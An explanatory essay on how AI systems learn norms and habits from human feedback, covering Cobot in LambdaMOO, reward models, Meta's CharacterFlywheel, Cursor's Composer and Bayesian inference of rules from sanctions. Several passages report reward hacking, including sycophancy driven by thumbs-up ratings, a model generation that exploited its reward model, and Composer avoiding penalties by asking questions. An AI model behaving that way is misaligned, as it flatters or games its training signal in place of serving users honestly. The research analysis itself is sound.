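# How AI systems learn social norms and habits from people, and what goes wrong when the feedback is unrepresentative

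## Norms, conventions and habits, and what a machine can learn them from

AI systems that talk with people or work among them learn part of their behaviour from those people. A chatbot's tone, its readiness to disagree, the length of its answers and the phrases it overuses come partly from the text its developers trained it on and partly from feedback. Users and paid raters mark some answers as better than others, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more common. Robots in homes and hospitals similarly have to fit in with how people already queue, greet and interrupt each other. The people who give feedback may differ from those the system serves, so the system may pick up habits, including mistaken ones, that suit only some of them.

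Suppose a care robot is in its first week at a retirement home, where it pours the coffee in the common room at eleven. Most residents take milk. Everybody calls the glazed room at the back "the ship", though nobody remembers why. People wait their turn at the counter, and when a man reaches past two others for a cup, one of them tells him off.

These regularities look much the same on camera, because in each case most people do a certain thing most of the time. They differ in what would happen if everyone else stopped. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) recommends asking people that question in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*. A resident who likes milk in coffee would go on taking it even if everyone else drank theirs black. A resident who kept saying "the ship" after the others had switched to "the conservatory" would only cause confusion.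 If half the room began pushing in, those still waiting their turn would feel foolish and would probably complain.

### Milk, "the ship" and the queue

The milk example illustrates a habit. *Pro-environmental habits*, an article on habit research in sustainability science, follows the psychologist Verplanken in defining habits as "memory-based propensities to respond automatically to specific cues", which people acquire by repeating a behaviour in a stable context. According to the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, psychologists think that pairings of cue and response form faster when they predict a good outcome, and that eventually the cue alone can set off the action.

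A machine's "habit" is only a stable tendency to respond in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and the word doesn't imply that the machine experiences anything. Such habits still resemble human ones fairly closely in one respect, since the cue is enough to trigger them without a reward. For example, a language model that learned in training to open its answers with a compliment may keep doing so with customers, even though it no longer earns a reward for it.

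However many people share a habit, it does not become a norm by being common. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, make the point with the same milk: lots of people put it in their coffee, but they do not demand it of each other. (They call it a widespread preference. It is a habit as well once the hand goes to the jug by itself.)

"The ship" is a convention, an arbitrary regularity that people keep to because others do. Most philosophers still start from David Lewis's 1969 account, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably the received view. Greetings are the usual example. A handshake, a bow or a kiss on the cheek works equally well, so long as everyone in the group settles on the same one.

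Lewis built his account on coordination problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates with two people who want to dine together and do not care whether they meet at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they do not, so there are two good solutions and nothing about the restaurants to decide between them. On Lewis's definition a regularity in such a recurring situation is a convention when

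- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that all but one at least conform;
- everyone would likewise prefer general conformity to some rival regularity, if all but one at least conformed to that.

All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rival regularity makes a convention arbitrary. The conditional preference sustains the convention and also explains how quickly it can change. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The change went smoothly, Bicchieri suggests, because nobody wanted to keep left once they expected everyone else to keep right.

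The demand for common knowledge has drawn much criticism. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned another with similar effort and it would have served them as well. If he is right, a robot can take part in the convention of "the ship" without representing the alternatives. On Lewis's stricter account, the robot merely matches what the residents do. Burge's account seems more useful here because it leaves open how much a participant has to understand.

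The queue is a social norm: a rule that members of a group follow and demand of each other. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. In a later paper, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write this as a list of five items:

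N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the direction and force of the demand, which ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for what is merely permitted to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is prevalence, or how much people actually comply. P is high for both queueing at the coffee counter and milk, but D_f is high for queueing and zero for milk.

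Norms depend heavily on context. In an experiment in the 2020 paper, 80 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a beach, and typed what one is supposed to do there or not allowed to do there. Of the 80 prescriptions made up of the ten most frequent for each of eight scenes, 70 appeared in only one scene; for prohibitions, the figure was 37 out of 80. Free listing probably exaggerates the effect, because people type what comes to mind first. Another 100 people, asked whether prescriptions from other scenes applied to the one they were shown, rejected them only about half the time. Still, a robot that has learned how to behave at a coffee counter can't be assumed to know how to behave at a funeral.

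Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, think it too optimistic to require that a norm be both common and demanded. The rule against cheating, for example, is often broken even though hardly anyone approves of cheating. Their system therefore stores how often people do something separately from whether people think it permissible. Malle and colleagues come close to this view, since they grant that demand sometimes persists after a practice has begun to decline. However one defines a norm, a learner should keep frequency and permissibility separate.

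Bicchieri defines social norms by what people believe about each other. People follow a norm because they believe that most of the people who matter to them both follow it and think one should. These beliefs can be false. Bicchieri cites a UNICEF study in which, in the median country, half of the caregivers who disapproved of physical punishment used it on their children anyway. One possible explanation is that each caregiver saw others punish their children and assumed they approved of it, a mistake that a machine learning only from behavior would also make.

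### The dispute over sanctions

A sanction is a visible response to a breach of a norm, from a frown to a penalty. The man at the counter was scolded. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* lists scolding as an informal sanction, along with ostracism and gossip. Gossip is hard for a machine to learn from because the person it concerns usually does not hear it, and neither would a robot that had poured someone's coffee out of turn.

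Scholars disagree on whether sanctions are part of the definition of a norm or only tend to accompany one. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* reports that the field has no generally accepted definition and that authors differ on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as rules that typically show up in regular behaviour, which social sanctions and pressure keep in place. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* models the norm itself as a pattern of sanctioning that every member of the group applies. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition, because a community might never have needed them to uphold a given norm, and it would still be a norm.

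Bicchieri's position explains why both camps are partly right. Expectations define the norm, but a norm often asks people to do something they would rather not do, and without enforcement they could easily stop following it. A convention doesn't need enforcement, because whoever deviates from it is directly worse off. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes a similar distinction. Expecting others to drive on the right may be reason enough to do so, whereas a rule that goes against self-interest also needs the expectation that others will mind if it is broken. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since Lewis himself thought that people would reproach those who broke a convention. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only what conventions tend to become.

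The definition without sanctions is better for machine learning, because approval and disapproval can be rarest where a norm is strongest. Malle and colleagues observe that approval mostly comes when someone exceeds a norm, and that people voice disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high. In a common room where everyone queues, for example, nobody is scolded for pushing in, and nobody is praised for standing in line. If the definition required sanctions, it would imply that this room has no norm of queueing.

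### Policy, reward and where the learning goes

Learning a norm, convention or habit changes a machine's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose what to do or say. The policy assigns a probability to each option. When a resident reaches past the queue, the robot's policy might assign 60 per cent to pouring the coffee and 40 per cent to waiting. For a language model, the options are the possible next fragments of text, and it produces an answer by making many such choices in sequence.

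A reward is a number that scores what the system did. Training formulas differ in detail, but all adjust the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This principle was known long before computers could use it. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* gives the textbook example of a rodent in a cage, which learns by trial and error that pressing a lever brings a pellet and so presses it more often.

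People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers collect judgements on a sample and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would rate a response. They then use its predictions in place of human ratings. The judgements of the people who rated the sample therefore shape the answers that every user gets.

A single number also fails to distinguish one person's preference from a community norm. Suppose one resident complains because the robot forgot her milk, and another because it served someone who had jumped the queue. Both complaints may enter training as the same −1. Malle and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of plain reward learners, which need additional mechanisms to separate the two. Comparing many people's behaviour can help, because one person's unusual wish will not recur across them. The 2019 paper adds that such learners cannot express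 what they have learned or detect that two norms conflict. This last criticism no longer holds for language models, which can produce pages on the ethics of queueing, but the rule in a model's output may not be the rule that shapes its behaviour.

Where the system stores what it learns matters a great deal. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes the weights, which all users of the model share. The context is the text the model processes in the current conversation. Many systems also keep a saved memory, which contains notes on one user that the software adds to that user's later conversations.

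A user who is tired of compliments can type "stop flattering me" or give a thumbs-down. Typing the instruction changes the context, so the flattery may stop for the rest of the conversation, or for months if the system saves the instruction to memory, but other users see no change. A thumbs-down usually doesn't affect the current conversation, but if the developer trains on it, it slightly shifts the weights for everyone, and with them the shared dispositions that some sociologists call a machine habitus. An error in the weights therefore affects even people who never gave feedback, while an error in memory mostly affects the person who caused it.

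### The signals

The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a deliberate rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers interpret as a rating, which takes some guesswork. A resident who leaves half a cup of coffee may dislike it, or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, looks around, and finds that no one objects. The child still can't tell whether throwing shells is obligatory or just allowed. Olson and Forbus use a theory of evidence that can give weight to "obligatory or optional" as a pair, without dividing it between the two. A reward alone has no comparable way to record this ambiguity.

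Four kinds of signal can carry people's manners into a policy:

- Ratings, where people knowingly score a response or choose between two.
- Behaviour read as ratings, such as continuing a conversation, copying an answer or putting the same question in other words.
- Observed conduct and sanctions, meaning what people do among themselves and how they react when someone steps out of line.
- Success or failure in coordinating, as when the robot says "the ship" and the resident either walks to the right room or looks puzzled.

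Malle and colleagues also list explicit instruction as a source of norms, though they think it is rare in daily life. Few coffee counters, for example, have a sign about queueing. They acknowledge that some people teach norms badly and that a few will try to corrupt the learner, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They would trust the community to make up for some teachers' failings, as it does for children, which is reasonable if the rest of the community is also teaching the machine.

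The system learns only from the signals it receives, which come from only some people on some occasions. In the common room, they come from residents who are up at eleven, drink coffee and do not mind talking to a machine. The woman who finds the robot too loud has taken her cup upstairs without complaining. If the system counts her behaviour as a rating at all, it probably counts it as a good one.

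## Learning from users' approval and disapproval

In 2000, researchers let the regulars of an online community called LambdaMOO train a chat agent, Cobot, by rewarding and punishing it. LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual mansion that Pavel Curtis had founded at Xerox PARC ten years earlier. Users typed actions as well as speech, so one could "comfort" another and everyone in the room would read about it. Cobot spent most of its time in the mansion's Living Room, where there were usually five to twenty users and something happened about every eleven seconds. The experiment was tiny by today's standards, but the researchers ran into several of the difficulties that companies now report with thumbs-up buttons.

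### Cobot and its trainers

Cobot had been in LambdaMOO since September 1999 and mostly answered questions about who interacted with whom. On 10 May 2000 it also began to act unprompted. Every few minutes, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, it chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent;
- start a topic (four actions: propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe*);
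- start a "roll call" (two actions, one using a noun and one a verb phrase from recent talk), a local word game in which somebody announces something like "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in;
- comment on the room, for example "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, which gave Cobot's learning algorithm a positive or a negative number. LambdaMOO already had verbs that people used, often playfully, to show approval or disapproval, and the researchers counted some of these too, with a hug as a small reward and a spank as a small punishment. The program credited feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action and passed some of it back to earlier ones, which caused errors. Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, but those replies were not part of the training, so a user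 who hugged it for a witty reply might be rewarding a sports headline from two minutes before.

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues trained a separate Cobot policy for each user, from that user's feedback alone, rather than one policy for the whole community (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006). They had three reasons. First, people liked different things, and the algorithm would have wasted time discovering this. Second, feedback was scarce, at fewer than 700 events a month, and users would lose interest unless they soon saw an effect. Many small learning problems were quicker to solve than one large problem that had to keep track of some 250 people. Third, the researchers expected a few users to do much of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everybody else.

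When several users were in the room, Cobot acted on a mixture of their policies. Suppose roll calls have a probability of 0.99 under one user's policy and 0.22 under a newcomer's, which is still even across the nine actions, two of which are roll calls. If the mixture were a plain average, Cobot would choose a roll call about 61 per cent of the time with both users present, and 22 per cent of the time after the first user left.

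By 10 October Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions, and users had rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One of those 15, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, about 19 per cent of the total, and M's policy came to choose roll calls with a probability of 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the room. S's policy chose these with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it had chosen evenly among its options. If all users had shared one policy, M's feedback might well have led Cobot to fill the Living Room with roll calls for people who never asked for them.

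For most users, Cobot learned a policy that chose among its actions almost evenly, because they had given too little feedback, or feedback too inconsistent, for the algorithm to detect a preference. A few users had preferences that depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been many, and User P followed Cobot to its usually empty "home" and trained it differently there.

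In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and a rising average reward is the usual sign that it works. Cobot's average reward fell, and Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so a trick that once amused them might annoy them a few months later. The second is that users stopped giving feedback when they were getting what they wanted. M and S both gave less feedback as the months went by, even though Cobot's behaviour in their presence had shifted strongly towards what they rewarded.

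The second explanation is persuasive for M and S, but they are only two users, and a bored user stops giving feedback just as a contented one does. The policies in the logs did match the rewards. Ranking the nine actions by M's average reward gave almost the same order as ranking them by M's learned policy. That doesn't show that Cobot made the Living Room a nicer place. Isbell and colleagues report that Cobot was perhaps the room's most popular resident, but also that some users complained of spam and of a change in how people talked there. LambdaMOO let users "gag" an object to hide its text, and anyone who had gagged Cobot had no further reason to punish it.

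Cobot also learned without rewards, by copying. To "zap" somebody in LambdaMOO is to rub your feet on the carpet and give them a static shock. Some users meant this as a friendly greeting and others as a sign of extreme displeasure. Cobot kept counts of how people responded to each user's zaps and responded the same way.

### From comparisons to a reward

Cobot had only nine actions, few enough for users to rate each one many times. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers rely on a reward model. In the standard method, they first collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. They fit a reward model to these choices. Then they train the language model so that answers with a higher predicted reward become more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

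The second step mostly relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further a is ahead, the closer the probability gets to 1.

Suppose a user writes that she wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. In answer a, the assistant congratulates her and offers tips. In answer b, it asks how much she can afford to lose. If a partly trained reward model scores them r(a) = 1.2 and r(b) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

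Now a rater picks b. Training minimises the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is −ln(0.31) = 1.17. It would have been 0.37 if the rater had picked a. Each score moves in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, r(b) rises by 0.345 to 0.745 and r(a) falls by the same amount to 0.855. The difference shrinks to 0.11, and the predicted preference for a drops to 53 per cent. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same billions of weights, so this correction also shifts the scores of other answers that open with congratulations or with a question about money.

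If 100 raters make this comparison and 70 of them pick a, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(70/30), about 0.85. The 30 who wanted the question about losses only make that difference somewhat smaller. The formula contains no information about who they were, or whether they were the ones who had lost money in restaurants. A policy that simply maximises the reward will give answer a to everybody.

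The formula also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. This means that a score for an answer about restaurants can't be compared with a score for an answer about algebra. Meta found that this has practical consequences when it used the method on a large scale.

### CharacterFlywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company refined the model behind these characters over 15 generations, starting from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed the other eight between then and April 2025. For each generation, trained annotators compared answers, both in logged conversations and in their own chats with the characters. Meta used their choices to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, which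 then guided the training of the next generation.

Meta tested the deployed models in A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or the new version. Each test lasted seven days, typically with a tenth of the traffic on each version. The tests measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and depth (the amount of use per person who used them at all). Seven of the eight deployed models improved on both. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, though for different versions. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6 per cent in the second generation to 5.8 per cent in the eighth.

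Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new models caused people to chat more, but it doesn't show that chatting more did them any good. The training also made the models worse at mathematics. By the seventh generation, the score on a benchmark of hard problems had dropped from 68.0 to 50.5 per cent, though that may be acceptable for a role-playing companion.

The twelfth generation was the failure, as depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth barely moved. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest figure of the project, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Training had produced answers that the first reward model overrated. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Meta has since sensibly treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

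The team ran into the problem of incomparable scores when looking for difficult prompts to train on. Choosing the prompts whose answers had the lowest average scores picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because long conversations got low scores whatever the quality of the answers. Choosing the prompts whose answers varied most in score worked better, because it compares answers only within a prompt.

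### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs

Meta tried training models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. The predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up were informative, and in a small study they ranked successive versions of the chat model much as the annotators' reward model did. But Nie and colleagues judged that four biases made such signals unsuitable to optimise directly.

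- Feedback comes late. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then rewarded the concrete answer that it made possible. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at friendly endings. People tend to rate as they leave, when the text is full of thanks and good-nights, so flattery gets the credit for the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT, which followed its GPT-4o update of April 2025.
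- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation. A model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the answer at all.
- Earlier mood colours the rating. If the user was already pleased a few messages ago, the reward model learns to look for signs of that, and pays too little attention to the latest answer.

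In LambdaMOO, the software credited a user's hug to the wrong action. This closely resembles the first two cases. In all three, the user's approval is sincere, but the software attaches it to the wrong thing.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that when users' behaviour is read as a rating, the data contain no definite negatives. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as much and had no use for a copy. Answers also differ in how likely they are to prompt any action. People are more likely to copy a recipe or a block of code than a consoling remark, so a model that treats "not copied" as "bad" would learn to be less consoling.

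Meta compromised by using annotators' preferences for the reinforcement learning and using predicted thumbs and continuations only as extra scores when selecting example answers for the model to imitate. That seems right given how the signals behaved. A signal can be accurate enough to compare two finished models and still be a poor training target, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including the good-nights.

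Removing the reward for a habit does not always stop a model from developing it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from each answer before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers trace this increase to the earlier turns in the training conversations, whose style the model copied and then exaggerated.

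Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone further than Meta. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company trains its coding model, Composer, directly on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

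When training Composer, Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands therefore never earned a negative reward, and training made them more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite bias and favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Both biases came from how the companies turned behaviour into numbers, and neither shows whether users wanted more questions or fewer.

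Cursor's success does not really contradict Meta's verdict, because whether an edit is still in the code some time later depends a good deal on whether it works, whereas a heart on a goodnight message isn't tied to any such test. Jackson and colleagues add that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, since people who need working code complain when they don't get it, and that the company learns from each exploit what to repair. This holds only for failures that users notice.

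### Learning from the next message

Most users never press a feedback button, but many give feedback in their later messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5 per cent were new attempts at an earlier request that included feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. Typed feedback therefore consists mostly of complaints, a pattern Cobot's makers had also seen.

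A written complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because it usually identifies what was wrong. Jin and colleagues turn such complaints into comparisons between answers without asking anyone to compare them. The model receives the conversation, its unsatisfactory answer, the user's next message, and a model-written summary of the user's tastes based on their earlier conversations. It then writes a revised answer, which counts as preferred, while the original counts as rejected.

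The training method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r(a) with

β × ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where π(a) is the probability of answer a under the model in training, π_ref(a) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly preferences count. To make the preferred answer "win", training has to raise its probability relative to the rejected one. The changes go into the model's weights.

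Jin and colleagues also learned from requests that got no feedback. For each one, they generated 64 answers, had a reward model score them using the user's summary, and trained on the best and the worst.

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On conversations held out from training, an AI judge imitating the user preferred its answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 per cent of the time. After training on the revisions, this rose to 52.0 per cent, and to 54.9 per cent when the model was also given the user's summary. Ten human participants, judging 50 answers each, preferred the trained model to the starting model 72.6 per cent of the time.

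The team also trained a model on fresh answers written without access to the complaint or the original answer, and it reached 46.3 per cent. So nearly 14 of the 19.5 points gained needed no user feedback, and about 6 came from revising answers in response to it. The figure of 6 may be too low, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with Llama's, so a complaint did not always fit the answer it was supposed to correct.

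Quality filtering mattered more. Without it, the improvement on the same kind of test shrank to 2.5 points, because the raw data included poor prompts, harmful feedback and users who contradicted their own earlier requests. The filter relies on a reward model, so a user's correction counts only if it also scores well by a standard that didn't come from that user's feedback.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without revised answers altogether. Their example is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer was to be YES or NO only. The researchers now run the same model over its old answer twice, once with the original conversation and once with the objection added as a hint about the future. For each token y_i (a word or fragment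 of a word) they compute

A_i = ln(π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens))

where x is the conversation before the answer and o is the user's next message. A token that the objection makes less likely gets a negative value, and training lowers its probability. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.60 at first and 0.06 with the objection in view, its value would be ln(0.1), or −2.3. The word "YES" itself loses nothing. Training thus moves the model towards what it would have written had it known the reaction, a procedure the authors call self-distillation.

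The update is more precise than a thumbs-down, which would have lowered "YES" along with the rest. Messages that contain no feedback also have little effect. When a user who had asked for help with an email then asked for 27 × 4, the values were close to zero throughout.

With about 14,000 real conversations, the gains were consistent but mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction-following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a set that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. With a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B improved by 1.4 and 0.6 points on the first two tests and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts.

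Adapting to one person worked far better. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons after only 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Learning from a real user would probably take longer, because real people are less consistent and get tired of giving feedback.

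### One person's wish and everybody's default

Adapting quickly to feedback is useful for a single user but risky when it changes weights that all users share. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the model should produce a vegan recipe without concluding that pasta is vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example. In that study, a model sorted real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it judged that only 47.9 per cent should.

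Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to sort the feedback within a single message. A request is a Fix if every fully valid answer to the original task would have to satisfy it, and a Spec if only some valid answers would. Anything that gives no clear direction for the original task is Null. In the paper's example, correcting a fact is a Fix, asking for an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and asking for an unrelated poem is Null. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, Specs train a separate component that decides whether each new answer needs such a refinement, and Nulls teach nothing. The distinction resembles the one between a community's norm and a resident's taste for milk, but it depends on a model sorting the feedback correctly. A request for simpler language, for example, might be a personal taste, or it might mean that the answer was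 too hard for most people who ask.

*UPSHIFT* (November 2026) avoids the problem by keeping the shared weights frozen and using a person's past conversations to steer the model for that person only. It assumes that when users intervene, the next answer will on average suit them better than the last. This assumption can fail in a particular conversation because the model may misunderstand, or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task or changed goals.

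### The case for learning from users

The most obvious argument for using this feedback is scale, since people produce it through ordinary use and nobody has to pay for each judgement. Freshness may be more important, because judgements of old conversations can be a poor guide to new ones. When Meta's reward models were tested on the next batch of comparisons from live chats with annotators, they picked the preferred answer only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic rather than older prompts increased engagement depth by 10.6 per cent.

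Users also ask for things that annotators would not think of. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two widely used sets of annotated preferences. Variety among people also helped. Training on data from 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

Users also know things that a model cannot work out for itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, the comment raised the share of resolved complaints from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. When only the revision based on feedback had solved the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. These figures are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with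 the automatic test of whether a complaint had been resolved. The checkers and the test agreed much better on answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors. On those answers, feedback raised the share repaired from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent for the large model and from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent for the small one. If AI judges overlook such repairs, studies that rely on these judges, including those of Jin and Kleine Buening, may understate what users contribute.

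### The case against

The arguments against learning from approval and disapproval concern how well this feedback represents users. Approval comes late and at the wrong moments, satisfied users say nothing, and a few people may supply much of the feedback. Some users will also deliberately push a model towards bad behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish a harmless correction from a hostile one, and that repeated interaction could reward evasive or misleading answers.

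These objections apply most strongly to training on raw approval. They apply less to corrections in which the user says what was wrong, particularly when something outside the conversation can confirm them, such as running the code. Tone and taste can seldom be checked this way, so it is safer to keep what one user teaches from changing the answers that others get. Cobot's makers did this in 2000 with 254 separate policies, one per user. Most of those users gave little feedback, so their policies learned next to nothing.

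## Inferring a community's norms from conduct and sanctions

Cobot learned mostly from feedback directed at it, but a newcomer to a human group has far more evidence to learn from. The care robot in the common room can also watch which doors residents use, which they avoid, and whom they tell off. Nobody states the rule, so the robot has to infer the one that best explains what people do.

### Working backwards from a scolding

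Bayesian updating is the standard way to do this. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely that observation would be if the rule were in force, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(rule | observation) = P(observation | rule) × P(rule) / P(observation)

Suppose the common room has a red door and the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the red door is off limits, bags are off limits, or there is no rule about either. Residents miss some breaches, so assume a breach draws a sanction with probability 0.5. They also scold by mistake, so assume an innocent entry draws one with probability 0.02.

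A man without a bag now comes in by the red door, and a resident scolds him.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of a scolding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door forbidden | 33.3% | 0.5 | 92.6% |
| Bags forbidden | 33.3% | 0.02 | 3.7% |
| No rule | 33.3% | 0.02 | 3.7% |

One scolding raises the probability of the red-door rule to about 93 per cent, because a scolding is 25 times more likely under that rule than under either alternative. If the man had carried a bag, the robot could not have told what he was scolded for, and the red-door and bag rules would each have had a probability of 49 per cent.

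Starting again from the original probabilities, we now see five people without bags come in by the red door, and nobody objects. The probability of this is 0.5⁵, or 0.031, if the red door is off limits, and 0.98⁵, or 0.904, if it is not. The probability of the red-door rule therefore falls to about 2 per cent. The other two hypotheses remain equally likely, at about 49 per cent each, because nobody has brought in a bag.

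Silence is weaker evidence than a scolding, and its weight depends on how often people object to breaches. If residents scolded only one breach in twenty, the same five entries would leave the probability of the red-door rule at 30 per cent. A robot that overestimates how often people object will therefore conclude too quickly that conduct is permitted.

Conduct can make up for missing sanctions. Suppose the red door is the shortest way to the coffee, and a robot expects people to use it 80 per cent of the time if that is allowed and 10 per cent if it isn't. After seeing three people walk round to another door, the robot raises its probability that the red door is forbidden from 33 to 98 per cent, although nobody has scolded anyone. This works only if the robot is right about what people want. If they avoid the red door because it sticks, the robot has learned a rule that doesn't exist.

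People also learn from sanctions aimed at others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The remark changes the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears it and so is not punished by it.

### Agents that punish as their group does

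In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built simulated agents that learn from every sanction in their group, including those they did not see. In one of the paper's two games, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and all prefer eating to planting. Agents can also zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 of the target's points.

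Each agent has a classifier, a network that learns from the shared record of zaps to estimate whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. If an agent could have zapped another but didn't, the record counts this as approval. An agent gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not. The prediction also feeds into the agent's policy. The researchers never specify which behaviour is wrong, so the classifier's predictions depend entirely on what the group has punished before.

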